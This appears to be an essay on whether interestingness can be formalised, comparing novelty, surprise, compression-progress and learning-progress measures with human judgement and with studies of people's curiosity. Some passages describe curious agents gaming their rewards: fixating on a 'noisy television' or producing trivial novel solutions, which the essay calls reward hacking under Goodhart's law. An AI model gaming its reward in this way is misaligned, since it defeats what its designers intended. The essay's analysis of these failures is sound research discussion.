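# Can interestingness be formalised, or must a learned model stand in for human judgement?

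## What judging interest involves, and why machines now have to do it

A program that starts from the axioms of arithmetic and applies the rules of logic in every possible order will, given enough time, print every theorem that follows from those axioms. All of its output will be true, but hardly any of it will be worth reading. Nearly every line will look like "7 + 0 = 7" or "8 + 0 = 8", or like a known fact with an irrelevant condition added. A mathematician who tried to read it would give up long before reaching the theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

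The good lines differ from the others in their interestingness, which is how far something is worth attention or further work for a given observer with given knowledge. The observer may be a person, a community or a machine. Programs for automated mathematical discovery have included some rule for judging interestingness since the 1970s, as Gangloff recounts in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026). Researchers still disagree about whether a rule can ever be adequate, or whether a model that imitates human judgement must replace it.

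The same problem arises outside mathematics. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine a machine learner that gets stuck rearranging silverware. Each new arrangement is a task it can learn, and there is always another, so it never moves on to anything else.

A definition of interestingness has to include the observer because the same item can interest one observer and bore another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) treats interestingness as a relation between an object and the learner's current state. For example, a seven-year-old can learn a lot from a multiplication table that their teacher already knows. Gangloff expresses the same idea by giving each observer $c$ (Gangloff's term is "evaluator") a value function $I_c$, which assigns a number $I_c(x)$ to every result $x$. Only the order of the numbers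 matters, and $c$ finds $x$ more interesting than $y$ when $I_c(x)$ is larger than $I_c(y)$.

What interests an observer depends on their resources as well as their knowledge. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from the journal *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates scientific hypotheses, for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight the system produced 108 strategies and discarded 107 of them. The remaining strategy was to glue together, rather than dissolve, the protein clusters that switch on the MYC gene. Her laboratory had considered nothing like it. Weeks later Pertl repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate added, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis.

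### Interest and its neighbours

Interest is easy to confuse with truth, difficulty or novelty, and some well-known formulas for it really measure one of these. Truth is plainly not enough to make a statement interesting, and it isn't necessary either. Euler's conjecture about sums of powers held mathematicians' attention for nearly two centuries before a computer search in 1966 found a counterexample. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand is difficult but dull, and a page of random digits is dull even though it is almost certainly new.

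Usefulness comes closer to interest, but a result can be useful without being interesting. Nearly every calculation uses the commutative law, a + b = b + a, yet a working mathematician has nothing further to find out about it. Scientists, though, value mathematics for what it lets them model, compute or predict, Gangloff notes, whereas a pure mathematician wants to know whether a result belongs in a compact framework from which one could rebuild the rest. A result can also be interesting without being beautiful. Few people have called the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem beautiful, since it relied on a computer to work through more than a thousand cases, but it settled one of the most famous questions in mathematics.

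People usually want some novelty and some difficulty, so these qualities are evidence of interest, though neither is the same as interest. Zhang and colleagues describe "interesting" as roughly worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel, and concede that both criteria are hard to define, let alone quantify.

### Why selection is now the bottleneck

The silverware problem arises in open-ended search, a process meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal. Science is one such process, and a child's play is arguably another. A chess program can score each move by whether it brings a win closer, but an open-ended search has no such goal to score against and needs another way to choose what to try next.

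For a long time people could judge which ideas were interesting, because producing ideas was slow. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes how that changed at arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and arXiv introduced a new limit on submissions as a stopgap. Gault (2026) reports that the limit is two papers a month for each author and quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope". The limit reduces how many papers an author can send to the volunteer moderators, but it doesn't help them decide any faster whether each paper has enough "scholarly interest".

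Laboratories have a similar problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists who use AI report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift toward safer questions. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that the backlog had grown for 41 percent of the 637 scientists surveyed, but warns that recruitment through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users.

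Part of this backlog comes from a shortage of testing, which better selection would not fix. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) puts the validation of AI-generated ideas first among the questions for policymakers and funders. But when testing is slow, a bad choice of what to test also wastes more time. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, Buntz (2025) reports that Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on the Co-Scientist team, thought the constraint was already shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

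In mathematics, checking whether a result is correct is easier to separate from judging whether it is interesting, since software can check a formal proof without any laboratory. Even perfect proof-checking would not help readers pick out the most valuable papers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, after giving simple prompts about 4,000 open problems to an internal model. Woit (2026) wrote in *Slopocalypse* that he planned to spend part of the evening, "like everyone else", sorting through the list for anything of interest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, concedes in RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* that going through all the new papers every day has become impossible without AI tools to select the most valuable.

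Self-improving systems provide another reason to automate the judgement of interest. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe such a system as a cycle: it learns from data or tasks, uses what it has learned to generate new ones, and then learns from those. They argue that the process is not truly open-ended if people have to filter what the system generates. The system therefore needs its own criterion for choosing among its outputs in every cycle.

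### Proxies and Goodhart's law

No instrument measures interest directly, so a program has to use a measurable proxy. Candidates include how rarely the program has encountered something, how long a theorem's proof is compared with its statement, and compression progress, which is the number of bits by which a learner's description of its data shrinks when it finds a new regularity.

Every proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, which Zhang and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They give the example of an agent that is rewarded for novelty and produces trivial solutions that differ only on the surface.

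Woit sees something similar in OpenAI's mass release. Mathematicians earn credit by solving open problems, but Woit regards solved problems as a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters. A person who solved a hard problem had usually understood something new and could explain it to others, whereas a machine can supply the solution without the understanding. Woit is a hostile critic, and the suggestion that OpenAI set out to exploit the incentive is a guess about motives. Mathematicians had also posed these problems themselves, so the solutions answered questions they had thought worth asking, but the point about the proxy holds whatever OpenAI intended.

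### Three jobs for a formula

Someone may propose a formula for interestingness as a definition, a predictor or a target, and critics can easily fault it for failing at something its inventor never meant it to do.

If the formula is meant as a definition, it should specify what interestingness is. Critics can test it with counterexamples, such as random noise that scores high or a great theorem that scores low.

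As a predictor, it should rank the items that people go on to select above the items that they pass over, and the test is a record of actual choices. Gangloff spells out the assumption that connects such a record with interest. Let $y_c(x)$ be 1 if observer $c$ singles out $x$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\Pr[y_c(x) = 1] = F_c(I_c(x)),$$

where $F_c$ is some increasing function. In words, the more interesting $c$ finds a result, the likelier $c$ is to single it out. If that is right, a long enough record of choices reveals the order of $c$'s interests, up to noise. It is not always right. Authors and curators sometimes put a result in the foreground because it is good for teaching.

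A search can use a formula for interestingness as its target, trying to make the formula's value as large as possible. The only real test of a formula used this way is to look at what the search finds after a long run.

Success at one of these jobs does not carry over to the others. Gangloff finds that mathematicians tend to single out theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, so the ratio of the two lengths has some value as a predictor. But nobody would offer it as a definition of mathematical interest, and it would be a hopeless target, because a program could raise it without limit by stating the results of enormous, pointless calculations. The ratio predicts as well as it does among theorems that people chose to write down, and those people had already left out the pointless calculations, which an automated search would not exclude.

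Even a correct definition of interestingness might be little help in choosing anything. Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise this problem with compression progress, the measure their own work builds on, because a learner can tell how much it has learned from an object only after doing the work of learning.

### Handing the judgement over

Those who distrust formulas can delegate the judgement, and the oldest way is to delegate it to people such as referees, editors and arXiv's moderators. These people have the large advantage of belonging to the community whose interest they are judging, but they are few and slow.

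A user can also put the question to a general language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of writing to predict and produce text. Zhang and colleagues, who call a model used this way a model of interestingness, reason that people constantly write about what interests and bores them, so a network trained on their writing will have absorbed the distinction. Scientists already use language models for such judgements. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. Those developing a specific question typically brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. All of the scientists had enrolled in an OpenAI plan for researchers, so the data cannot show how common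 this is among scientists generally.

The remaining option is to train a model on choices people have made. Gangloff does this for theorems, fitting a simple statistical model to the results that mathematicians mark as important, include in lists or give names to. Such a model reproduces the taste of the community whose choices it was trained on, along with that community's conventions. It is harder to tell whose interest a general language model reflects. Gangloff also worries that a language model's judgement of a theorem may reflect memorised information about which theorems became well known.

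In practice people mix these arrangements. Infobae reports that Pertl and a colleague, both specialists, spent almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist before it read any papers, because it had mistaken the protein clusters for the drug when they were the target. Co-Scientist then made all 107 rejections, working from the corrected question.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that interestingness can be defined mathematically as the compression progress a learner can expect. Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written formulas fail once a system optimises them, and that a language model should judge instead. Gangloff would fit the judgement to what experts select and complement it with a language model, trusting neither a single formula nor an untested language model.

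These positions overlap. Zhang and colleagues still use a formula, learning progress (the recent change in how well a learner performs a task), to find tasks that the learner is ready for. Herrmann and Schmidhuber grant that asking a language model has worked in practice, but they object that what a human would want to learn next may not be what helps a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge. They disagree about which observer the judgement should serve, and agreement with human choices, however close, would not settle that.

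## Measuring interest by novelty and surprise

The simplest formulas for interestingness reward whatever is new to the observer or contradicts its expectations. Researchers have mostly used visit counts, distance from earlier items, prediction error and Bayesian surprise. All four can give high scores to worthless things, though the worthless things that score highly can differ from one measure to another.

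Three streams of ones and zeros illustrate the differences. The constant stream is all ones. The coin stream records fair coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The pattern stream runs 0000101011101100011111001101001 and then repeats. It looks like coin flips, but a short rule generates it. A symbol is 1 if the symbols two and five places earlier differ, and 0 if they match. Most people would probably call only the pattern stream interesting, at least until they had worked out the rule.

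### Visit counts

A count-based program keeps a tally $N(s)$ of how often it has met each situation $s$, and pays itself a reward that shrinks as the tally grows. A common choice is

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

so that the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Such bonuses are popular in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the task itself seldom pays anything, the bonus at least sends the agent somewhere it has not been. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, credit counting with what was then the best result on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

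The scores depend on what the program treats as a situation. If it counts single symbols, all three streams stop being novel almost at once. If it counts the last 20 symbols as one situation, the constant stream contains one situation, the pattern contains 31, and the coin can produce more than a million ($2^{20}$). The pattern would then stop being novel after a few repetitions, while the coin would stay novel for hundreds of thousands of flips.

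The difficulty is worse with camera images, because two images almost never match pixel for pixel, so nearly every image would have a count of one. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the usual solution, the "pseudo-count". A statistical model of the images seen so far replaces the table of counts. It estimates how familiar a new image is, and so determines which images are treated as alike.

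### Distance from earlier items

Instead of counting exact repeats, a program can measure how far a new item lies from the most similar ones it already has. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used this idea, which they call novelty search, to evolve small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm produces many slightly different networks, keeps the highest-scoring ones and varies them again. In the conventional version of the experiment, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. Under novelty search the score ignored the goal, and measured only how far the robot's finishing point $x$ lay from other robots' finishing points:

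$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest points among the current population and an archive of points that were unusual when they first appeared.

The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. Rewarding closeness solved it in 3 of 40 runs, no better than selecting networks at random (4 of 40). Novelty search solved it in 39. A robot rewarded for closeness gets stuck in a dead end near the goal, whereas under novelty search, finishing in that dead end no longer scores well once a few robots have done it. Stanley and Lehman later used results like this one to make a general argument against objectives.

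Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for rewarding closeness. A robot could now leave the maze and always find a new place to stop in the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. This is much the same problem as the endless rearranging of silverware that Zhang and colleagues imagined.

A novelty measure can score random coin flips above a repeating pattern. Suppose the novelty of a 20-symbol stretch is the number of places in which it differs from the most similar earlier stretch. Even after a thousand stretches of coin flips, the next one will usually differ from all of them in at least three places. A repeating pattern soon produces exact copies of its earlier stretches, so its novelty falls to zero.

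### Deciding which differences matter

Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it finished because, as they explain, reaching a location is what matters in a maze. If they had compared the robots' speeds or the number of turns they made, the search would have collected robots that were novel in those respects instead. The experimenters supplied a judgement about mazes when they chose what "dist" should compare, since the formula for $\rho$ contains none.

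The choice of description did not have to be very exact, but all the descriptions that worked well recorded where the robot went. Recording its position 200 times along its route, instead of once at the end, did not significantly hurt the search, and neither did rounding its finishing point to a fairly coarse grid. But when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, success fell to 11 runs out of 40. Robots in quite different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so this description left out some of the differences that would have led the search onward.

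No description of the streams is neutral. The physicist Satosi Watanabe explained why in the 1960s with what he called the ugly duckling theorem. Suppose that every possible grouping of objects counts as a property that its members share. The three streams allow eight groupings, including the empty one, and any two streams appear together in two of them, the pair alone and the group of all three. So the pattern resembles the constant as much as it resembles the coin. With $n$ objects, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties. Some pairs become more alike than others only when somebody gives certain properties more weight.

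Deciding how much each difference matters is easy for a maze, but for theorems or hypotheses it is close to deciding which ones are interesting. Anyone who says that two theorems differ in a way that matters has already made part of the judgement that the formula was supposed to make. Measures that count how often a situation has occurred have the same weakness, because a program has to treat some situations as the same before it can count them.

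### Prediction error and the noisy television

Prediction error seems to avoid this choice by letting the learner's own mistakes show what is new to it. The learner guesses what will come next and earns more reward the worse its guess turns out to be. In the version that Burda and colleagues studied, an agent sees $x_t$, takes action $a_t$, and then earns

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

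where $p$ is the probability that its model gave to what happened next and $\phi$ is a summary of the image. The reward is large when the agent thought the outcome unlikely.

Some choice remains in picking the summary $\phi$. Agents that tried to predict raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details accounted for most of their prediction error. But summaries from a neural network with random, untrained weights worked surprisingly well, so an arbitrary choice of $\phi$ is sometimes good enough.

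Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone, without showing them any game's score, in 54 simulated environments. With a summary trained to capture what the agent's own actions affect, the agents outscored a randomly acting player in 75 percent of the Atari games. Another curious agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The reward formula contains nothing about games, but Burda and colleagues suspect that the agents did well partly because designers lay out games so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things. If so, the environments already contained human judgement about what is interesting.

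The three streams show what can happen without a designer's help. If the logarithm is to base 2, the error is measured in bits. A learner soon predicts the constant stream perfectly, so its error there falls to zero. On the pattern, its error is about one bit per symbol until it finds the rule, and zero afterwards. On the coin, its error stays at one bit per flip, since nobody can do better than even odds. A learner that seeks out prediction error will therefore leave the pattern as soon as it understands it and keep watching the coin.

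Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a screen of random images and never leaves. Such a screen is in effect a large number of coin flips. In the test world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of a 30-by-30 grid shows the agent 200 fresh coin flips on every visit. The best guess for each flip is one half, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$ however long the agent trains. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes watching the television as reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted to encourage. This is a case of Goodhart's law, because error stops being a fair sign of how much there is to learn once an agent starts to look for it.

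Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in ordinary games, so they built an environment designed to cause it. Their agent started in a nine-room maze, in the room farthest from the goal, and received an external reward only for reaching the goal. Without a curiosity bonus it never found the goal, and with the bonus it typically learned to get there every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The result is milder than the thought experiment, in which the agent stops making progress altogether, but this agent also had an external reward that gave it a reason to leave the television.

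The remote control mattered because a summary that keeps only what the agent's actions affect should filter out a television that flickers by itself, but cannot filter out one that the agent operates.

Burda and colleagues point out that a poor model, or a limited view of the environment, can cause the noisy-television problem even without true randomness. A learner that remembers only the last four symbols can never use the pattern's rule, which reaches back five, so its surprise will stay at about 0.97 bits per symbol.

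Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991. The first remedy for the problem with this method, from the same year, was to reward a fall in the error, called learning progress, instead of the error's size.

### Bayesian surprise

A coin flip is hard to predict, but after a few hundred flips it teaches an observer next to nothing about the coin. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, therefore measure how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a set of hypotheses $M$ and gives each a probability $P(M)$. After seeing data $D$ it revises them to $P(M \mid D)$ by Bayes' theorem, and its surprise is

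$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the hypotheses form a continuum. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the data leave every belief where it was, however improbable the data were. Any particular run of 100 flips is wildly improbable, for example, but if two hypotheses make it equally improbable, it gives no reason to prefer either.

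Take an observer who knows nothing about the coin and considers every bias $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After one head, the density of its beliefs changes from 1 to $2\theta$, and its surprise is

$$\int_0^1 2\theta \log_2(2\theta)\, d\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

The surprise mostly declines from there, though a tail straight after the head is worth 0.38 bits, because it rules out a coin that always lands heads. By the hundredth flip the surprise is down to about 0.007 bits, while the prediction error is still a full bit. An observer of this kind would get bored with the noisy television. Itti and Baldi make the same point about a shower of randomly coloured pixels, which keeps triggering simple colour and motion detectors but soon stops being surprising.

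An observer who considers only biases will treat the pattern as another fair coin and lose interest just as fast. Suppose another observer gives the pattern's rule a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a fair coin the rest. Each symbol that the rule predicts correctly doubles the odds in the rule's favour. The surprise per symbol climbs from less than 0.001 bits to about 0.09 at the tenth symbol, and has almost vanished by the twentieth. That rise and fall resembles a person getting interested, working something out and moving on. It happens only because someone included the rule among the hypotheses beforehand, so this measure depends on a choice of hypotheses, just as distance and counts depended on a choice of differences.

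Bayesian surprise also doesn't measure whether a belief is worth having. A reader who has no idea of a stranger's seven-digit telephone number gains about 23 bits by looking it up, more than 80 times as much as from the first coin flip.

Itti and Baldi tested the formula on eye movements. Eight people watched video clips of street scenes, television and video games, and 72 percent of their 10,192 gaze shifts landed on places the formula rated more surprising than average. Where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot, the figure was 84 percent. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20 percent better than the best rival measure, which detected visual outliers. This is good evidence that surprise attracts the eye. But the program measured surprise only in low-level features such as colour and movement, and a glance is much weaker evidence of interest than a decision to spend a month on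 something.

### What people find interesting

The noisy-television problem can affect people too. Modirshanechi and co-workers had participants search for rewards in an environment with a highly random region that contained none. The participants kept exploring that region, and novelty explained their choices better than surprise or information gain did. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, had earlier found that novelty drives people's exploration before they find a first reward, while surprise speeds up their learning. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) disputes such a sharp division between novelty and surprise and places both on one mathematical spectrum. A formula may still predict fairly well what people do, even if it makes a poor target for a machine.

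From the 1950s, long before anyone built a curious agent, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne studied novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict as sources of interest. He called these properties "collative" because a person notices them by comparing one thing with another. Berlyne argued that people like a stimulus more as it becomes more complex, up to a point, and then like it less. This criterion would reject the constant stream as too simple and a screen of static as too complex. It can't separate the coin from the pattern, though, because they look equally complex to someone who hasn't found the pattern's rule.

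Paul Silvia's account can separate them because it includes the observer's abilities. Silvia found that people are interested in things that they judge to be new or complex and also feel able to understand. Psychologists call the second judgement coping potential. Someone who suspects that the pattern follows a rule, and thinks they could find it, has a reason to keep looking that they don't have with the coin. In *Design for Interest*, Yoon, Desmet and van der Helm applied the idea to product design and ran two workshops on their prediction that new or complex products interest people who also feel able to deal with them. None of the four formulas contains a term for whether the observer could come to understand the item.

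Silvia's two conditions, novelty and coping potential, may not be enough outside the laboratory. Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type*, ran four studies with 993 people in all. In one, 41 people kept a diary of interesting things for a week. The two conditions no longer predicted how interesting an entry was once the analysis included its pleasantness, relevance to the person's goals and departure from social norms. In the largest study, 496 people each described a recent event that had interested them. The two conditions together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with 18 percent for all five factors, and only relevance to goals was a significant predictor.

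That study is a harsh test of Silvia's account, because everyone had picked an event that already interested them, the rating was of how intense the episode felt, and the coping question asked whether human action could have changed the event's consequences, not whether people felt able to understand it. The importance of goals is harder to dismiss, since goals predicted interest in all four studies, including among people reading a book, leaving a cinema or watching ice hockey. Measures based on counts, distances, prediction errors or changes of belief all leave out the observer's goals.

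## Measuring interest by progress in learning or compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber later developed the idea of rewarding a fall in error into a general theory. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argues that data interest an observer for as long as the observer is learning to describe them in fewer bits.

### From storage to interest

The observer in this theory starts by storing everything it has ever sensed and done. Schmidhuber estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could store a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits a second, roughly the data rate of a watchable film.

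A second part of the observer, the compressor, looks for regularities that let it store the same record in less space. Someone who has seen many faces can keep one typical face in memory and describe each new face by how it departs from that. A face close to the typical one then needs few bits, and Schmidhuber identifies this shortness with beauty. If $L(D,t)$ is the number of bits that the observer needs at time $t$ to describe data $D$, we can write beauty as $B(D,t) = -L(D,t)$. Interest is the rate at which beauty grows:

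$$I(D,t) = \frac{\partial B(D,t)}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial L(D,t)}{\partial t}.$$

A very regular face can therefore be both beautiful and dull, if the observer has nothing more to learn from it. Sitting in the dark is dull for the same reason. White noise is also dull, because its description is long but never gets shorter.

The last part of the observer is a controller, which chooses what to do next. Its reward is the number of bits saved, and it learns to seek situations where the observer is likely to save more.

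Real learners improve in steps, so in practice the reward is a difference,

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h),$$

where $h$ is the whole history so far and $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for it. Schmidhuber insists on testing the old and new compressors on the same history. Otherwise the bits added by new observations could hide an improvement, or a run of easy data could look like one.

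The count has to include the compressor's own model of the data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber write of a two-part description, which in symbols is

$$C(p,h) = \ell(p) + \ell(h \mid p),$$

the length of the model plus the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. Without the first term, an observer could copy its entire history into the model and report that nothing remained to explain. Schmidhuber also gives a version that adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the time needed to reconstruct the history is worth as much as saving one bit.

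### A thousand bits

Suppose an observer has stored 1,000 alternating bits (010101 and so on) one by one, and then notices the rule. "Write 01 five hundred times" might take 50 bits in some programming language, so the observer gains 950 bits of compression. If another 1,000 alternating bits arrive, the observer's existing compressor already handles them as well as any new one could, so the gain is zero.

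With 1,000 coin flips, a learner almost certainly has nothing to gain at any point. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, but fewer than $2^{981}$ descriptions of 980 bits or less. So fewer than one sequence in 500,000 has a description that saves even 20 bits, whatever the programming language.

Under this theory, the alternating bits are interesting briefly and the coin flips never are, which is the ranking most people would want. But the result depends on which regularities the compressor can find. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which a short program can generate although its digits look random. For an observer that only collects statistics about which digits follow which, π would be as boring as coin flips. No method can find the shortest program for all possible data, so every real compressor searches for some kinds of regularity and misses others. Whoever builds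 the compressor chooses which kinds it searches for, much as they would choose a distance in novelty search or hypotheses in Bayesian surprise.

### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber claims that scientists, artists and comedians all seek compression progress. In science, an unusually large gain is a discovery. Newton's law of gravity can be written in a few symbols, and it shortens the record of every falling apple. Einstein's general relativity shortens the record further by explaining observations that did not match Newton's predictions.

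General relativity is a weaker example of compression progress than it seems. The best-known departure from Newton's law was in the orbit of Mercury, which turns 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that changing the law's exponent from 2 to about 2.00000016 would remove the discrepancy. The extra digits take perhaps 30 bits to encode, far fewer than a new theory of space and time. Hall's change therefore gives the larger saving on Mercury's orbit alone, though measurements of the Moon later counted against it. Yet hardly anyone has found it as interesting as Einstein's theory.

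A defender could answer that general relativity also reconciled gravity with the rest of Einstein's physics, which shortened the description of much more than Mercury's orbit. The defender could add that the theory led physicists to expect further gains, such as the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919. Both answers seem partly right, but the second explains interest by expected progress, and the formula measures only progress already made.

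Schmidhuber suggests that a listener choosing the next song should avoid both one just heard ten times, which has no regularities left to find, and one so strange that the listener can't find any. This fits the fact that people who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people who haven't.

The theory fits less well with a recording that someone has known by heart for twenty years and still plays every week. Schmidhuber can say the recording is no longer interesting but still beautiful, or that it brings back a first kiss, which the theory treats as a separate, external reward. But a C major scale has a shorter description than any Chopin nocturne, and few people would call the scale more beautiful. Schmidhuber compares beauty only among patterns that the observer classes as comparable, and gives no rule for deciding which patterns are comparable.

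Timing matters in art as well. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that people prefer rewards that don't come too early, and that this preference often overrides the one for compression progress. A detective novel that named the murderer on page one would help readers make sense of the clues sooner, but most would enjoy it less.

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber explained a joke in terms of compression. As The New Atlantis (2009) retold it, three prisoners facing death are asked for their last wishes. The second, a German, wants to give a speech. The third, an Englishman, wants to be executed before the German. The last wish briefly puzzles the listener, but connecting it with the speech and a stereotype about Germans makes the whole story shorter to describe. Schmidhuber, who watched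 a mirror while learning to juggle, compares the laugh to the grin that appeared there each time the balls stayed up a little longer.

Compression progress explains why a joke works only once, and why explaining it slowly spoils it, since the rate of progress falls. It doesn't explain why the joke is funny, because a student who suddenly sees why a proof works may save far more bits just as quickly without laughing. Compression progress may be part of what the two experiences share, but something else must distinguish them.

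### Learning progress

Measuring compression progress exactly would mean recompressing all the data a learner has ever seen each time it learns something. Learning progress is a related measure that takes less computation, because the learner only has to track how well it does at each task. In Schmidhuber's 1991 system, one neural network predicted the environment and another predicted how much the first would change. Noise produced large errors but little lasting change in the first network, and the second could learn to predict that the change would be small.

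Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later proposed that the human brain also calculates the rate at which competence changes and uses it to steer motivation. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that this hypothesis has no agreed formula. One dispute is over how to count a decline in performance. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for counting the size of the change regardless of its direction. A learner that is forgetting a skill then has a reason to return to it, whereas a formula that counts only improvement would steer it away.

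Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that measures of learning progress usually ignore the size of the model, and that they also depend on which task someone has chosen to score. Compression progress counts the model's size, so the two can differ. Suppose a student memorises a list of 1,000 random bits. The student's error falls from half the bits to none, which is excellent learning progress. But the student's memory now holds 1,000 more bits, so the total description is no shorter and compression progress is zero.

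Working systems often simplify further. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that designs spaceships for arcade games. It first uses novelty search to produce ships as different from one another as possible. A neural network then learns to compress those ships into a few features, which the next round of search uses to measure difference. This partly answers the complaint that novelty search needs a person to choose the distance measure.

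Unlike Schmidhuber's observer, the program does not retain its earlier ships, and it searches for the most different ship instead of the one from which the compressor would learn most. Liapis and colleagues argue that the two searches coincide if the network compresses better after seeing more varied ships. That assumption would fail if the program could draw random static, but a human rule about what a spaceship looks like prevents this by rejecting any ship with disconnected pixels.

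### Whether people follow progress

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested learning progress on 382 people with an online guessing game. On each turn a player chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a monster from it, guessed which of two foods the monster liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the answer. In the second they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third the answer depended on both. The fourth was unlearnable because the program picked the favourite food at random every time.

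After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns to use as they liked. Of these players, 196 were told to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 were given no goal, but 52 of them still mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those expecting a test.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each player's choices. They gave every family $i$ a value

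$$U_i = w_{PC}\,PC_i + w_{LP}\,LP_i,$$

where $PC_i$ is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with that family and $LP_i$ is the absolute difference between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The higher the value, the likelier the choice. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ were fitted to each player separately. The model with both terms beat the models with only one, after a penalty for the extra term, for 71 percent of the players expecting a test and 74 percent of the others.

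Players whose choices mainly followed progress also learned more. About 64 percent of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong.

This is good evidence that people notice their own progress, but weaker evidence that they generally seek it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 in the group expecting a test and 0.08 in the other. The weights varied so much between players that many must have been negative, meaning those players tended to avoid families where their performance was changing.

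A sense of progress did not keep everyone away from the noise either. The players expecting a test spent 37 percent of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The formula may be part of the reason. It compares so few turns that someone guessing at random will show an average change of about 14 percentage points through luck, while someone who always guesses correctly will show none. A player with a short memory could easily mistake that change for learning.

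Other evidence also supports this approach, with similar reservations. Poli, Meyer and Mars, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress. When people moved on, both the progress they expected and the novelty of the next environment influenced where they went. According to *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, though, the effort people expect to spend does not affect how curious they are. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which interest is a rate of progress, because the same knowledge should then be less interesting when it takes twice as long to acquire.

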